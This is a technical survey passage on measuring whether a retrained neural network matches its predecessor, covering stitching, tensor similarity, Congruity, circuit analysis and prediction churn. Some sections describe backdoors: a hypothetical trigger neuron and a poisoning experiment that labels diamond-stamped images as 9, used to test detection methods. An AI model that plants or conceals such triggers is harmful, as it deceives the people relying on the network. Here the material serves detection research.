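Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, and two studies made it popular in 2021. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched convolutional networks that had the same design but started from different random weights. With task-loss matching and a single affine connector, the stitched network nearly matched the receiver's accuracy at most layers of a ResNet-20, and the worst stitch kept 80% of it. Direct matching worked well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed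 at several others.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that stitching together networks trained from different initial weights added at most about 3 percentage points of error. Stitching networks pretrained with labels to networks pretrained without them added up to 5 points. To check whether the connector alone could explain these results, they used an untrained network as the sender, and the errors were much larger, especially at late layers. They concluded that good networks of the same design tend to learn similar representations.

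They also argued that stitching has advantages over CKA. A connector can discard irrelevant content that would lower CKA. A loss of 3 points also has a practical meaning, whereas the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and 0.9 is hard to interpret.

### Why both directions are needed

A successful stitch shows only that the sender's layer contains what the receiver needs. Stitching in the opposite direction can still fail. Almudévar and Ortega, who prove a link between stitching and shared information, give the example of the input and output of a single layer. A connector of the same kind as the layer could convert the input into the output perfectly. But if the layer discards information, as a ReLU does when it turns both −1 and −5 into zero, no connector can recover the input from the output. Almudévar and Ortega therefore train one connector in each direction and use the lower score.

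If the clinic stitches the old network's early layers to the new network's later layers and the combined network works, the old layers contain the information the new later layers need. The clinic has to stitch the new early layers to the old later ones to find out whether retraining kept the information the old network needed.

Even two perfect stitches don't mean that the networks give the same outputs. Stitching the adder and subtractor together produces a network that gives the answers of whichever one supplied the head.

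Like RSVC's regression, a connector can draw on information that the sender has but never uses, so a stitch could work perfectly even if the two networks base their outputs on different information.

Grant designed Model Alignment Search (MAS) to reduce this problem. MAS learns a rotation for each network that gathers the activity affecting its behaviour into the first few coordinates. It replaces only those coordinates, whereas an ordinary stitch would replace the whole activation, and then rotates the result back. For example, if the rotated activations are (5, 2) in the old network and (3, 7) in the new one, and only the first coordinate matters, the new network continues with (5, 7). MAS also makes swaps between two inputs to the same network, which encourages the rotation to separate what the network uses from what it doesn't. Its score is the accuracy in the worst swap direction.

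In the counting networks, MAS needed about four coordinates to transfer behaviour well, while stitching worked almost perfectly with a connector that passed on only two. According to Grant, this is because a connector can draw on unused activity and needs to produce only one workable activation for each response, rather than the full range that occurs naturally. MAS is therefore a stricter test, although it may still include some irrelevant activity.

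Grant also tried MAS on a more realistic case, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that he had fine-tuned several times to be either toxic or nontoxic. Swaps between two toxic versions worked better than swaps between a toxic and a nontoxic version. But swaps between two nontoxic versions worked no better than those mixed swaps, so someone who compared a new model only with a nontoxic reference could have failed to detect that it was toxic.

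### When another layer scores higher than the layer itself

*Model Stitching* (2022) reported that stitching can reach surprisingly high accuracy. A sensible similarity measure should find that a layer is at least as similar to itself as to any other layer, and Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tested whether stitching does this in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then stitched every layer of each network to every layer of that network. They also tested whether each layer was most similar to its counterpart in a network trained from different initial weights.

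| Measure | Finds the same layer: ResNet-18 | Finds the same layer: transformer | Finds the counterpart: ResNet-18 | Finds the counterpart: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss stitching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct-matching stitching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Random guessing would find the right layer 12.5% of the time among the eight ResNet layers and 8.3% of the time among the twelve transformer layers, so both kinds of stitching did little better than chance at finding the matching layer in transformers. Task-loss stitching often failed even to match a layer with itself, which can happen because the connector's training rewards only performance. For example, if stitching layer 3 to itself gives 94.0% accuracy and feeding layer 6 into the same place gives 94.1%, the method rates layer 6 as more similar to layer 3 than layer 3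 itself.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the trained connectors were producing activations unlike any that the receiver normally has. Suppose a receiver has two neurons whose activations normally lie between 0 and 10, and it predicts "cat" when the first is larger than the second. A connector could send (500, 0) for every cat, and the receiver would classify them all correctly. To test for such activations, the researchers trained a detector for each layer to separate its normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detectors could tell the activations produced by task-loss connectors from normal ones almost perfectly. This was true even for some connectors from a layer to itself, which had left the activations unchanged at the start of training.

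Direct matching avoids the problem because it fits an affine map to the receiver's normal activations. If no such map can reproduce them, the stitched network performs badly and correctly gets a low score. Balogh and Jelasity also tested how well several measures tracked the accuracy of linear probes on different layers. Direct-matching stitching had rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 across their tests, while CKA's ranged from 0.63 to 0.99. But those tests compared layers at different depths, or layers from which they had deliberately removed information. Two retrained networks usually differ much less, so the correlations may be weaker for them.

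### Stitching networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, raise the more basic objection that a stitch can succeed even if the two networks rely on completely different features. Using handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, they trained one network to recognise the digits while the colours varied at random, and another to recognise the colours while the digits varied at random. They then trained a connector on pictures in which each digit had its own background colour. The stitch from the colour network to the digit network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

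The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so they removed the digits. They trained a sender on plain coloured squares and stitched it to a receiver trained only on grey digits. Given coloured squares, the stitched network predicted the "digit" assigned to each colour with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried.

A small example shows how an affine connector can do this. Let the sender's activation be (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for blue, and let the receiver's activation be (5, 2) for the digit 0 and (1, 6) for the digit 1. The map

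$$M=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\2&6\end{pmatrix}$$

turns red into a 0 and blue into a 1. Every answer is correct, but the stitched network knows nothing about shapes. All it needs is for the sender to keep the classes well apart.

Smith and colleagues replaced the sender with random noise by picking a random point for each class and scattering artificial activations around it. When they fed these activations into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 97% before the third block of layers and 100% at later points, compared with 76% on real pictures. Accuracy was below 5% before either of the first two blocks, so not all representations can be stitched together. In the digit experiment, increasing the scatter until the clusters overlapped lowered accuracy, which supports the idea that these stitches work because the clusters are separate.

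They also stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one that identified birds from recordings of their songs. When stitched at the last layer, the combined network assigned pictures to their paired bird-song classes 88% of the time, although the bird-song network identified only 78% of its own recordings correctly.

The last few experiments pair unrelated inputs and labels, which nobody would do when comparing a network with its successor. The first coloured-digit experiment is closer to retraining, because both networks perform the same task on the same pictures and reach high accuracy in different ways. The clinic could face the same situation if its new network had learned to recognise severe cases by a mark that one hospital's camera leaves on photographs. The stitch could succeed as long as the mark and the disease occurred together in the photographs used for stitching.

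The meaning of a failed stitch is less clear. Balogh and Jelasity consider task-loss stitching suitable for showing that two networks are *not* similar, because it fails even though the connector has so much freedom to succeed. Smith and colleagues object that training may have missed a good connector. Both points are reasonable, but the connector's starting weights matter. Balogh and Jelasity started each connector from the direct-matching solution, which Csiszárik and colleagues found gave the most stable results, while Smith and colleagues started from random weights. A failure is therefore better evidence of a real difference if the connector started from direct matching, and better still if several attempts fail.

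### Images that one network can't tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a way to detect when two networks rely on different information. For each training picture $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it until it becomes an artificial picture $x'$ that produces almost the same activation in the sender as $x$, though the two pictures may look quite different. They then train the connector on the artificial pictures, using the receiver's responses to those pictures as targets, and test the stitched network on real ones.

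If the sender recognises colours and the receiver recognises digits, the artificial picture for a 0 on red might be a red blur. Both pictures produce the same activation in the sender, but the receiver doesn't detect a 0 in the blur, so the connector learns to translate red into something other than a 0. The stitched network then disagrees with the receiver on real pictures. If the receiver also responded to colour, it would respond to the blur as it does to the original, and the connector would learn the right translation. The method needs the receiver's responses as targets. If the connector learns from the correct labels instead, the artificial pictures make no difference, because they change neither the sender's activations nor the labels.

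Athanasiadis and colleagues also introduced functional latent alignment (FuLA), a compromise between the two ways of training a connector. Direct matching can be too strict because it penalises differences that the receiver's later layers would ignore, and matching only the final output can be too lenient. FuLA compares activations at the stitch and at every later layer up to the last hidden one:

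$$L=\sum_l c_l\,\frac{\lVert\tilde a_l-a_l\rVert}{\lVert a_l\rVert}.$$

For layer $l$, $\tilde a_l$ is the stitched network's activation and $a_l$ is the receiver's own. The weights $c_l$ add up to 1 and are normally equal. Dividing by the length of $a_l$ keeps layers with large activations from dominating.

The researchers stitched four senders to the same receiver, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The senders were the receiver itself, a network with another seed, a network pretrained without labels, and a network trained on pictures in which coloured pixels revealed the class. They measured how well the stitched network's class probabilities agreed with the receiver's. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement at late layers for all four senders, whichever way they trained the connector, so direct matching does not solve the problem that Smith and colleagues found. With the artificial pictures,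 agreement for the sender that relied on coloured pixels quickly fell to chance level. Agreement fell more steeply the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's.

The new method also reduced a related problem, in which the connector learns clues that neither network has learned. The researchers marked pictures with coloured pixels that the networks had not been trained on. Ordinary connectors learned to use the pixels, but with the artificial pictures this effect was much weaker and often nearly disappeared. Similar results on other network designs and larger pictures make it unlikely that the method works only for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10.

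No method of training the connector was clearly best. On ResNet-18, FuLA and output matching gave similar agreement, and direct matching gave less. On transformers, output matching generally gave the highest agreement but used the unfamiliar pixels more. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a correct measure of functional similarity to check these scores against, so they judge the methods by whether the results make sense.

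A low score on this test doesn't necessarily mean a retrained network will behave differently in use. The artificial pictures start from noise and can be unlike anything the clinic's cameras produce, so two networks may disagree about them but agree on every real photograph. In the same study, networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs matched each other better than ordinary networks did. Ordinary networks may therefore differ in many such quirks even when trained on the same data. The test is more useful as a warning that two networks may disagree on inputs that differ from the test set. If they rely on different features of the images, they may stop agreeing when those features no longer occur together.

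### Stitching a retrained network to its predecessor

The clinic could compare its two networks by direct matching at several layers and in both directions. It should judge each stitch by how often its predictions differ from the receiver's, not by its accuracy. As with concept similarity, copies retrained with other seeds would provide a baseline. If the update caused much more disagreement than a change of seed, the clinic could use the artificial pictures to help find out whether the new network relies on different information.

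Some owners want to use the stitched network itself. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) applies stitching to self-driving cars, so that an existing driving policy keeps working after developers update the perception network that feeds it. The clinic could similarly translate the new network's activations for a monitor that reads the old network's activations. In these cases, whether the combination works matters more than whether the networks learned the same things. But a task-loss connector may feed the policy or monitor activations unlike any it has received before, so the owner should prefer direct matching if it works well enough, and test the combined system on both usual and unfamiliar inputs.

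## Can networks that agree on test data still compute differently?

Concept similarity, churn and stitching all require running both networks on a set of inputs, so they can't detect a mechanism that none of those inputs activates. Suppose the clinic's new network is a copy of the old one with an extra neuron in the last hidden layer. The neuron outputs $\operatorname{ReLU}(b-100)$, where $b$ is the brightness of one corner of the photograph. If $b$ never exceeds 80 in the test photographs, the neuron outputs 0 for all of them. Churn is then zero, CKA is 1, RSVC's scores equal the same-model baseline, and stitching works in both directions. But if a new camera printed a bright label in that corner, the neuron would activate and could change every diagnosis.

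Such a mechanism can arise by accident, or an attacker can plant it as a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a chosen trigger such as a small sticker. Adding more test photographs can reveal the backdoor only if one of them contains the trigger.

The extra neuron is visible in the weights whatever the inputs are. But comparing weights one by one doesn't work for separately trained networks, because their neurons may be in a different order. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) introduced a score called tensor similarity that avoids this problem for one special class of networks.

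### From weights to a table of coefficients

In these networks, the only nonlinear operation is multiplication. Their basic building block, the bilinear layer, computes two sets of weighted sums, multiplies them in pairs and combines the products:

$$f(x)=D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big).$$

$L$, $R$ and $D$ are tables of weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The input $x$ includes an extra entry that always equals 1, so the result can contain constants and single inputs as well as products of two inputs.

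Two networks can have different weights and hidden layers but compute the same function. For example, a one-neuron network can multiply $x_1+x_2$ by $x_1-x_2$, which gives $x_1^2-x_2^2$. A two-neuron network can get the same result by squaring $x_1$ in one neuron and $x_2$ in the other, then subtracting the second square from the first.

Each network can be written as a table whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the coefficient of $x_jx_k$. Multiplying out the one-neuron network's sums gives $x_1x_1-x_1x_2+x_2x_1-x_2x_2$, so the tables are

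$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ and $B$ differ only because $A$ lists $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ separately, with opposite signs, although the two products are equal and their terms cancel. Symmetrisation replaces each entry with the average of itself and its mirror image across the diagonal, so the −1 and 1 in $A$ both become 0, which turns $A$ into $B$. Every function that a bilinear layer can compute then has exactly one table.

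The simplest version of tensor similarity is the cosine similarity between the symmetrised tables. In the example, it is 0.71 before symmetrisation and 1 afterwards. A cosine similarity of 1 means that one table is a positive multiple of the other, so

$$\operatorname{sim}(f,g)=1\iff f(x)=\lambda\,g(x)\ \text{ for every } x,\ \text{with some } \lambda>0.$$

Comparing outputs on a finite sample cannot give this guarantee without further assumptions about the networks. Two networks can also pass the comparison when one's outputs are exactly double the other's, but an owner can rule this out by also comparing the sizes of the coefficients.

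### Averaging over random inputs

A plain cosine ignores the fact that some coefficients affect the outputs more than others. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore weight the coefficients so that the score equals the similarity of the two networks' outputs on random inputs, where each input number comes independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\operatorname{sim}(f,g)=\frac{\operatorname{E}[f(x)\,g(x)]}{\sqrt{\operatorname{E}[f(x)^2]\;\operatorname{E}[g(x)^2]}}.$$

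$\operatorname{E}$ is the average over all such inputs. These averages have exact formulas, so we don't need to generate any inputs. For example, $x_1^4$ averages 3 and $x_1^2x_2^2$ averages 1. Let $f=x_1^2-x_2^2$ and $g=x_1^2$. Then $fg=x_1^4-x_1^2x_2^2$ averages $3-1=2$, while $f^2$ averages $3-2+3=4$ and $g^2$ averages 3. The similarity is $2/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.58.

The guarantee applies only to a score of exactly 1, which a retrained network will almost never reach. The functions $x_1^2$ and $x_1^2+0.01\,x_2x_3$ have a similarity of 0.99998. But for the input (1, 10, 10), the first gives 1 and the second gives 2. Normally distributed numbers almost never get as large as 10, so this difference hardly affects the average. The score could therefore miss a mechanism that responds only to very unusual inputs.

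In networks with several bilinear layers, the number of coefficients soon becomes too large to write down, since even two layers produce products of four inputs. The researchers therefore work one layer at a time and symmetrise each layer separately. A score of 1 still guarantees proportional functions, but two networks that compute the same function may score less than 1. For example, one network could square $x_1$ and $x_2$ in its first layer and multiply the squares in its second, while another multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then squares the result. Both compute $x_1^2x_2^2$, but their first layers have no terms in common, so the layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0.

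### Forgotten digits and a hidden trigger

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the method on photographs of house-number digits, using a network with one bilinear layer. They trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, then added the other digits one at a time. After some further training on all ten, they removed the 9s, which made the network forget them, then put them back. They saved copies of the network throughout and compared the copies with each other.

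Tensor similarity clearly distinguished copies from stages with 9s and copies from stages without them, while CKA on the outputs and a direct comparison of the weights did so much less clearly. The researchers also calculated tensor similarity for each output, using only that output's coefficients. Nearly all the change after they removed the 9s was in the output for 9. In that output, the copies that had forgotten 9s resembled those that had never trained on them.

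Measuring accuracy on only the 9s would also have revealed the forgetting, so a second experiment, which used a hidden trigger, is the more important test. The researchers stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training pictures and labelled them all as 9s. The trained network classified 96% of pictures with the diamond as 9s, while its accuracy on clean test pictures remained at 81%.

To measure how well each method separated copies from before and after the attack, the researchers took the average similarity between copies from the same period and subtracted the average between copies from different periods.

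| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean pictures | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on pictures with the diamond | 0.62 |

Testing on pictures with the diamond gave the clearest result, but an owner can run that test only after discovering the trigger. Tensor similarity needed no pictures, and its score for the 9 output would show an owner where to look, but not that the cause was a black diamond. Ordinary retraining also changes a network's function, so an owner would need to know how much tensor similarity normally falls before treating a drop as suspicious.

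Most of these comparisons were between copies from a single training run, which are easier to compare than separately trained networks. In one test, however, the researchers used a second network trained with a different seed. They took its coefficients after it had learned 9s and subtracted the coefficients it had before. The first network's similarity to this difference fell when they removed the 9s from its training and recovered when they put them back. The method can therefore recognise the same change in function across different seeds, at least in a network this small.

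### The price of the guarantee

Tensor similarity works only for networks built from multiplications. A ReLU has a kink at zero that no finite sum of products can reproduce, so an ordinary ResNet has no table of coefficients to compare. Bilinear versions of transformers exist, but they also replace the usual attention calculation with multiplications. The clinic's supplier would have to train such a network from scratch, and the clinic would then have to decide whether it could replace the old one.

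The loss of performance may be small. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, loganriggs cites a 2020 comparison by Noam Shazeer in which a bilinear layer did better at filling in missing text than the gated linear unit, a slightly more complex layer. But the language model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used to test tensor similarity had only two layers and 2.9 million weights, so it isn't clear how useful the score would be for large models.

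Random inputs are also a poor substitute for photographs, because they look like static and an owner has little reason to care how a network classifies static. The researchers checked how much this matters by training small networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine different distributions of inputs. For eight of them, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with how similar the networks' outputs were on inputs from the distribution they were trained on. In the ninth, the last number was always −10, and the correlation was only 0.61. That number could almost never be the second-largest, so many of the weights had no influence on the result. Retinal photographs often have black corners, so many of the weights in the clinic's networks could be similarly irrelevant. Low tensor similarity would then be a reason to investigate, but the networks might still agree on every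 real photograph.

### Same answers, different algorithms

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, as the one-neuron and two-neuron networks do. Suppose the task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 contains each number once. One algorithm sorts the list and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. Another counts, for each entry, how many numbers in the list are smaller, then looks for ties. The two algorithms agree on every allowed list. But if a user later enters the numbers 1 to 9 and 11, the sorting algorithm rejects the list because 9 and 11 are both odd, while the counting algorithm finds no ties and wrongly accepts it.

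Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether it is possible to tell that two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They call an algorithm that explains a network's computation an interpretation, and any network it explains an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a procedure called Congruity:

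1. In each network, find components that have no effect on its answers to the task.
2. Change those components to create variants of the network, which should still use its original algorithm.
3. Draw two variants of network A and one of network B. Check whether the first A variant's activations are closer to those of the other A variant than to those of the B variant.
4. Do the same with A and B exchanged, and repeat both comparisons many times.

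The distance between two sets of activations is the error that remains when the best linear map, within a limit on how much it can stretch them, predicts one set from the other. The procedure uses whichever direction has the larger error. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of comparisons in which the two variants of the same network are closer, then

$$\text{congruity}=1-\lvert p_A+p_B-1\rvert.$$

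If the variants of A and B are indistinguishable, each comparison is like a coin toss, so both shares are about 0.5 and congruity is about 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, both shares are 1 and congruity is 0. Shares of 0.9 and 0.8 give a congruity of 0.3. The variants act as a baseline, much as copies trained with other seeds do for concept similarity.

Combining the two shares can hide a difference. If A's variants are nearly identical and B's are scattered widely around them, A variants are always closer to each other than to B variants, but B variants may also be closer to A variants than to each other. The shares are then 1 and 0, so the congruity is 1 even though the two groups are easy to tell apart. An owner should look at both shares as well as the combined score.

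### Six known algorithms and two families of language model

To test Congruity where they knew the right answer, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking lists of ten numbers. Four sorted the list first, and two relied on finding duplicates. The researchers translated each algorithm into a transformer, then trained 100 more transformers of various sizes to follow its steps. All 600 trained networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy would hardly have distinguished them.

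Networks that used the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 within the sorting family and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding families. Congruity can therefore show when algorithms are partly similar as well as when they are identical. Networks using the same algorithm varied in size, so differences in design alone do not explain the scores. But training forced every network to follow a known algorithm, and an ordinary network may not follow any algorithm as closely.

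The second test used language models with up to 2.9 billion weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes solve this task one way and Pythia models of several sizes solve it another way. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads that those studies had not found to be important for the task. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them.

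These results match the earlier findings, but GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and design, so their activations could differ even if they used the same algorithm. Two pairs of models from different families also had unexpectedly high congruity, which the researchers couldn't explain. A stronger test would compare models from one family that are known to use different algorithms.

Congruity also depends on its inputs, which in this test were 200 sentences. It would be particularly bad at finding a backdoor, because a component that responds only to a trigger has no effect on ordinary sentences. The procedure would class that component as irrelevant and might alter it to create variants. It would treat the extra neuron in the clinic's network the same way.

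### One network, many valid explanations

There may be no single correct answer to which algorithm a network uses. Researchers often explain a behaviour by looking for a circuit, a set of components and connections that reproduces the behaviour without the rest of the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively for explanations of a tiny network that computes XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. Finding different explanations for the old and new networks therefore would not show that the networks work differently.

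Larger networks show a related problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in the text, but they varied how common the tokens were. Circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common ones and contained different connections, as though the models had a special mechanism for rare tokens.

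The researchers then tested each circuit on tokens of every frequency. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequencies alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions with tokens of the same frequency gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to switch between two rules that relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could have missed very small differences in the Pythia models, but the results are good evidence that different-looking circuits can perform the same computation. Anyone who reports that a retrained network has a new circuit should therefore check whether the old circuit's counterpart in the new network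 still works.

One response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. An owner could then take an explanation of the old network and test whether its predictions also hold for the new one.

Sun and Toneva instead compare whole sets of implementations, so their result doesn't depend on which circuit someone happened to find. But this only works at a fixed level of detail. They prove that if any level is allowed, two networks with the same outputs on a task always count as having the same algorithm, because both match the one-step description "take the input and produce the output". If the description specified every weight, almost every retrained network would count as having a new algorithm. Anyone claiming that two networks share an algorithm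 therefore has to state the level of detail. In Congruity, the choice of which components to alter, and how, sets that level.

### When the algorithm matters

An owner who needs only equal accuracy has no reason to compare the networks' algorithms. Neither does an owner who needs matching predictions on a fixed set of inputs and can test all of them. If the clinic could run both networks on every photograph it would ever use, it would only need to compare their outputs.

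The algorithm matters when inputs may change in ways the owner can't test yet. The two ways of checking a list agreed until someone entered an 11. Similarly, a network that recognises disease from haemorrhages and one that relies on a camera's date stamp may agree until the clinic buys new cameras. Evidence that both networks use the same algorithm would make such a disagreement less likely. But networks that implement it differently may still fail on different photographs, so the clinic should test both once it has pictures from the new cameras.

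A monitor built for the old network may fail on the new one even if both use the same algorithm, but anyone who wants to reuse an explanation of the old network needs to know whether they do. If a regulator approved the old network after studying how it reaches a diagnosis, the reasons for that approval apply to the new network only if it works the same way at the level of detail the regulator examined.

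## How often do retrained networks disagree, and how is equivalence tested?

The clinic's doctors will notice when a retrained network's answers change, regardless of how it reaches them. A new seed alone can change many answers. In 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several photo datasets, changing only the initial weights, data order and random image alterations. The table compares the average churn, the share of images on which two networks disagree, with the sum of their error rates, which is the highest churn possible at their accuracy.

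| Collection | Accuracy | Churn | Most churn possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 12.1% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 53.5% |

Churn was between a third and a half of its maximum. Most of it came from pictures that the first network got wrong. But on ImageNet, the next network misclassified about 6% of the pictures that the first got right (negative flips).

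Fixing the seed removes only part of the churn. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, giving the networks the same initial weights lowered churn from 8.0% to 5.7%. Using the same data order as well lowered it to 3.7%, all of it caused by the GPU hardware. These networks are old and trained from scratch, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a current pretrained model would change.

### Retraining on different data

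Owners usually retrain because the data have changed. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured the effect on small networks that classify molecules and materials. To imitate a new data set, they drew a bootstrap sample: they picked examples at random from the original training set, with repeats allowed, until the sample was as large as the original. Each sample contains about 63% of the original examples, and any two samples share about 40% of them. For each of nine data sets, they trained one network on each of ten samples and compared all 45 pairs of networks.

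The average difference in accuracy between two networks ranged from 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points across collections. Churn, the share of predictions that changed, ranged from 8.0% to 21.8%. On BACE, a collection of molecules tested for biological activity, accuracy differed by 1.8 points, while 16.1% of the predictions changed.

Churn was highest in rare classes. In one collection, 30% of the molecules belonged to the positive class, and churn was 25.1% for those and 8.2% for the rest. Severe eye disease is also rare, so the clinic should calculate churn separately for severe cases. An overall figure of 5% could hide much higher churn among these cases, where changes matter most.

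These results probably overstate the churn from a typical update, which keeps most of the old data and adds to it. The training sets were also small, at 304 to 4,658 examples. But bootstrap samples all come from the same population, so they leave out any change in patients or cameras.

### Many good models, conflicting predictions

Churn compares two particular models, while predictive multiplicity concerns the whole Rashomon set, meaning all the models of nearly equal accuracy that an owner could equally well have chosen. Multiplicity exists when models in this set give conflicting predictions for the same input. One way to measure it is ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two models in the set disagree. If the old and new models both belong to the set, the churn between them can't exceed the ambiguity.

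Ambiguity can be much higher than average churn. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a released person will return to prison. They built 78 alternative scoring systems, which add up points for facts about the person, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two of these systems picked at random agreed, on average, on 91% of people, so average churn was 9%. But only about 70% of people received the same prediction from all 78, so ambiguity was about 30%.

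Agreement could have been much lower. If $r$ out of $K$ models are wrong about a person, then $r(K-r)$ pairs of models disagree about that person. For a given number of errors, the total number of disagreements is highest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone. If each of 78 models misjudged 35% of people, average agreement between pairs could be as low as 54%. The real models agreed more because they tended to misjudge the same people, and most of their disagreements were about people close to the threshold between the two predictions.

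This is encouraging, but the models were simple sums of points, not neural networks. They also had to meet extra conditions, such as giving lower risk scores for progress in rehabilitation, which may have made them more alike. The search found only some of the qualifying models, so the true ambiguity could be higher.

Multiplicity can help an owner anticipate churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* found that the inputs on which good models disagree often include most of those whose predictions change in a later update. Prastalo and Jablonka used only one extra retraining to rank test molecules by how unstable their predictions were. The top 30% contained 48% to 83% of the later flips, depending on the collection. The clinic could do the same before an update and ask doctors to review the least stable diagnoses.

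Someone still has to decide what to do when good models conflict. Singh and Castillo recommend giving each person the lowest risk score from any of the models, reasoning that doubt should favour the person. Compared with the average single scoring system, this lowered the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the share of recidivists who were missed from 17% to 31%. An eye clinic would probably want to do the reverse and refer a patient if any of its good networks recommends it, because missing a disease is worse than an unnecessary appointment.

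### What reduces disagreement

Bagging trains several networks on different bootstrap samples and averages their predictions. Bagging five networks cut churn by 40% to 54% on all nine chemistry collections without lowering accuracy, but required five times as much training.

For example, suppose a molecule's score varies between retrained networks around a mean of 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the network predicts "active" above 0.5. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two networks disagree about the molecule 43% of the time. Averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation to $0.1/\sqrt5$, or 0.045, and two of these averages disagree only 23% of the time. To get this full reduction, the owner has to use averages for both the old model and its replacement. If the old model is a single network and only the replacement is an average of five, they disagree 36% of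 the time.

Averaging reduces churn only from sources that vary between the averaged networks. A deep ensemble averages networks that start from different initial weights but train on the same sample, so the effects of that sample's peculiarities remain. Prastalo and Jablonka tested deep ensembles and two related methods. MC dropout averages repeated predictions with random neurons switched off, and stochastic weight averaging averages one network's weights over the later part of training. The methods' effects on churn ranged from a 22% reduction to a 12.5% increase, with no consistent direction. This suggests that the data caused more of the churn in these experiments than the initial weights did.

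Another approach is to train two networks together and penalise differences between their predictions. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained both networks on the same data and kept one. On ImageNet, this reduced churn between separate runs from 15.2% to 11.5% and slightly raised accuracy. Prastalo and Jablonka trained the two networks on different bootstrap samples and averaged their predictions. This reduced churn by a median of 65% and accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. But the penalty needs tuning. The strength that suited their small networks lowered a pretrained image network's accuracy by 26 points, and a much weaker penalty avoided this loss.

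Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, explain in theory why some common training methods produce models that agree. Anchoring is a method of proof, so an owner can't apply it to a network as a remedy. It compares two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ with their average $\bar f$, using the identity

$$\operatorname{mean}(f_1-f_2)^2=2\big(\operatorname{MSE}(f_1)+\operatorname{MSE}(f_2)-2\operatorname{MSE}(\bar f)\big).$$

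For example, if the correct value is 1 and the models predict 0.8 and 0.4, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, and their average has a squared error of 0.16. The right-hand side is $2(0.40-0.32)=0.16$, which equals the square of the difference between the predictions, 0.4. Two models can therefore disagree a lot only if averaging them would noticeably reduce the error. If training has already achieved nearly all the error reduction that averaging could provide, the models' predictions must be close.

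Stacking combines $k$ separately trained models in a weighted sum. The expected squared disagreement between two such combinations is at most $4(R_k-R_{2k})$, where $R_k$ is the expected error with $k$ models. If going from 10 to 20 models lowers the error from 0.110 to 0.108, the limit is 0.008, so the predictions typically differ by no more than about 0.09. Eaton and colleagues prove similar results for gradient boosting, which adds simple models one at a time, and for larger neural networks and deeper decision trees. The neural network result assumes that training finds nearly the best network of a given size, which ordinary training may not do. All these results limit differences between scores rather than churn.

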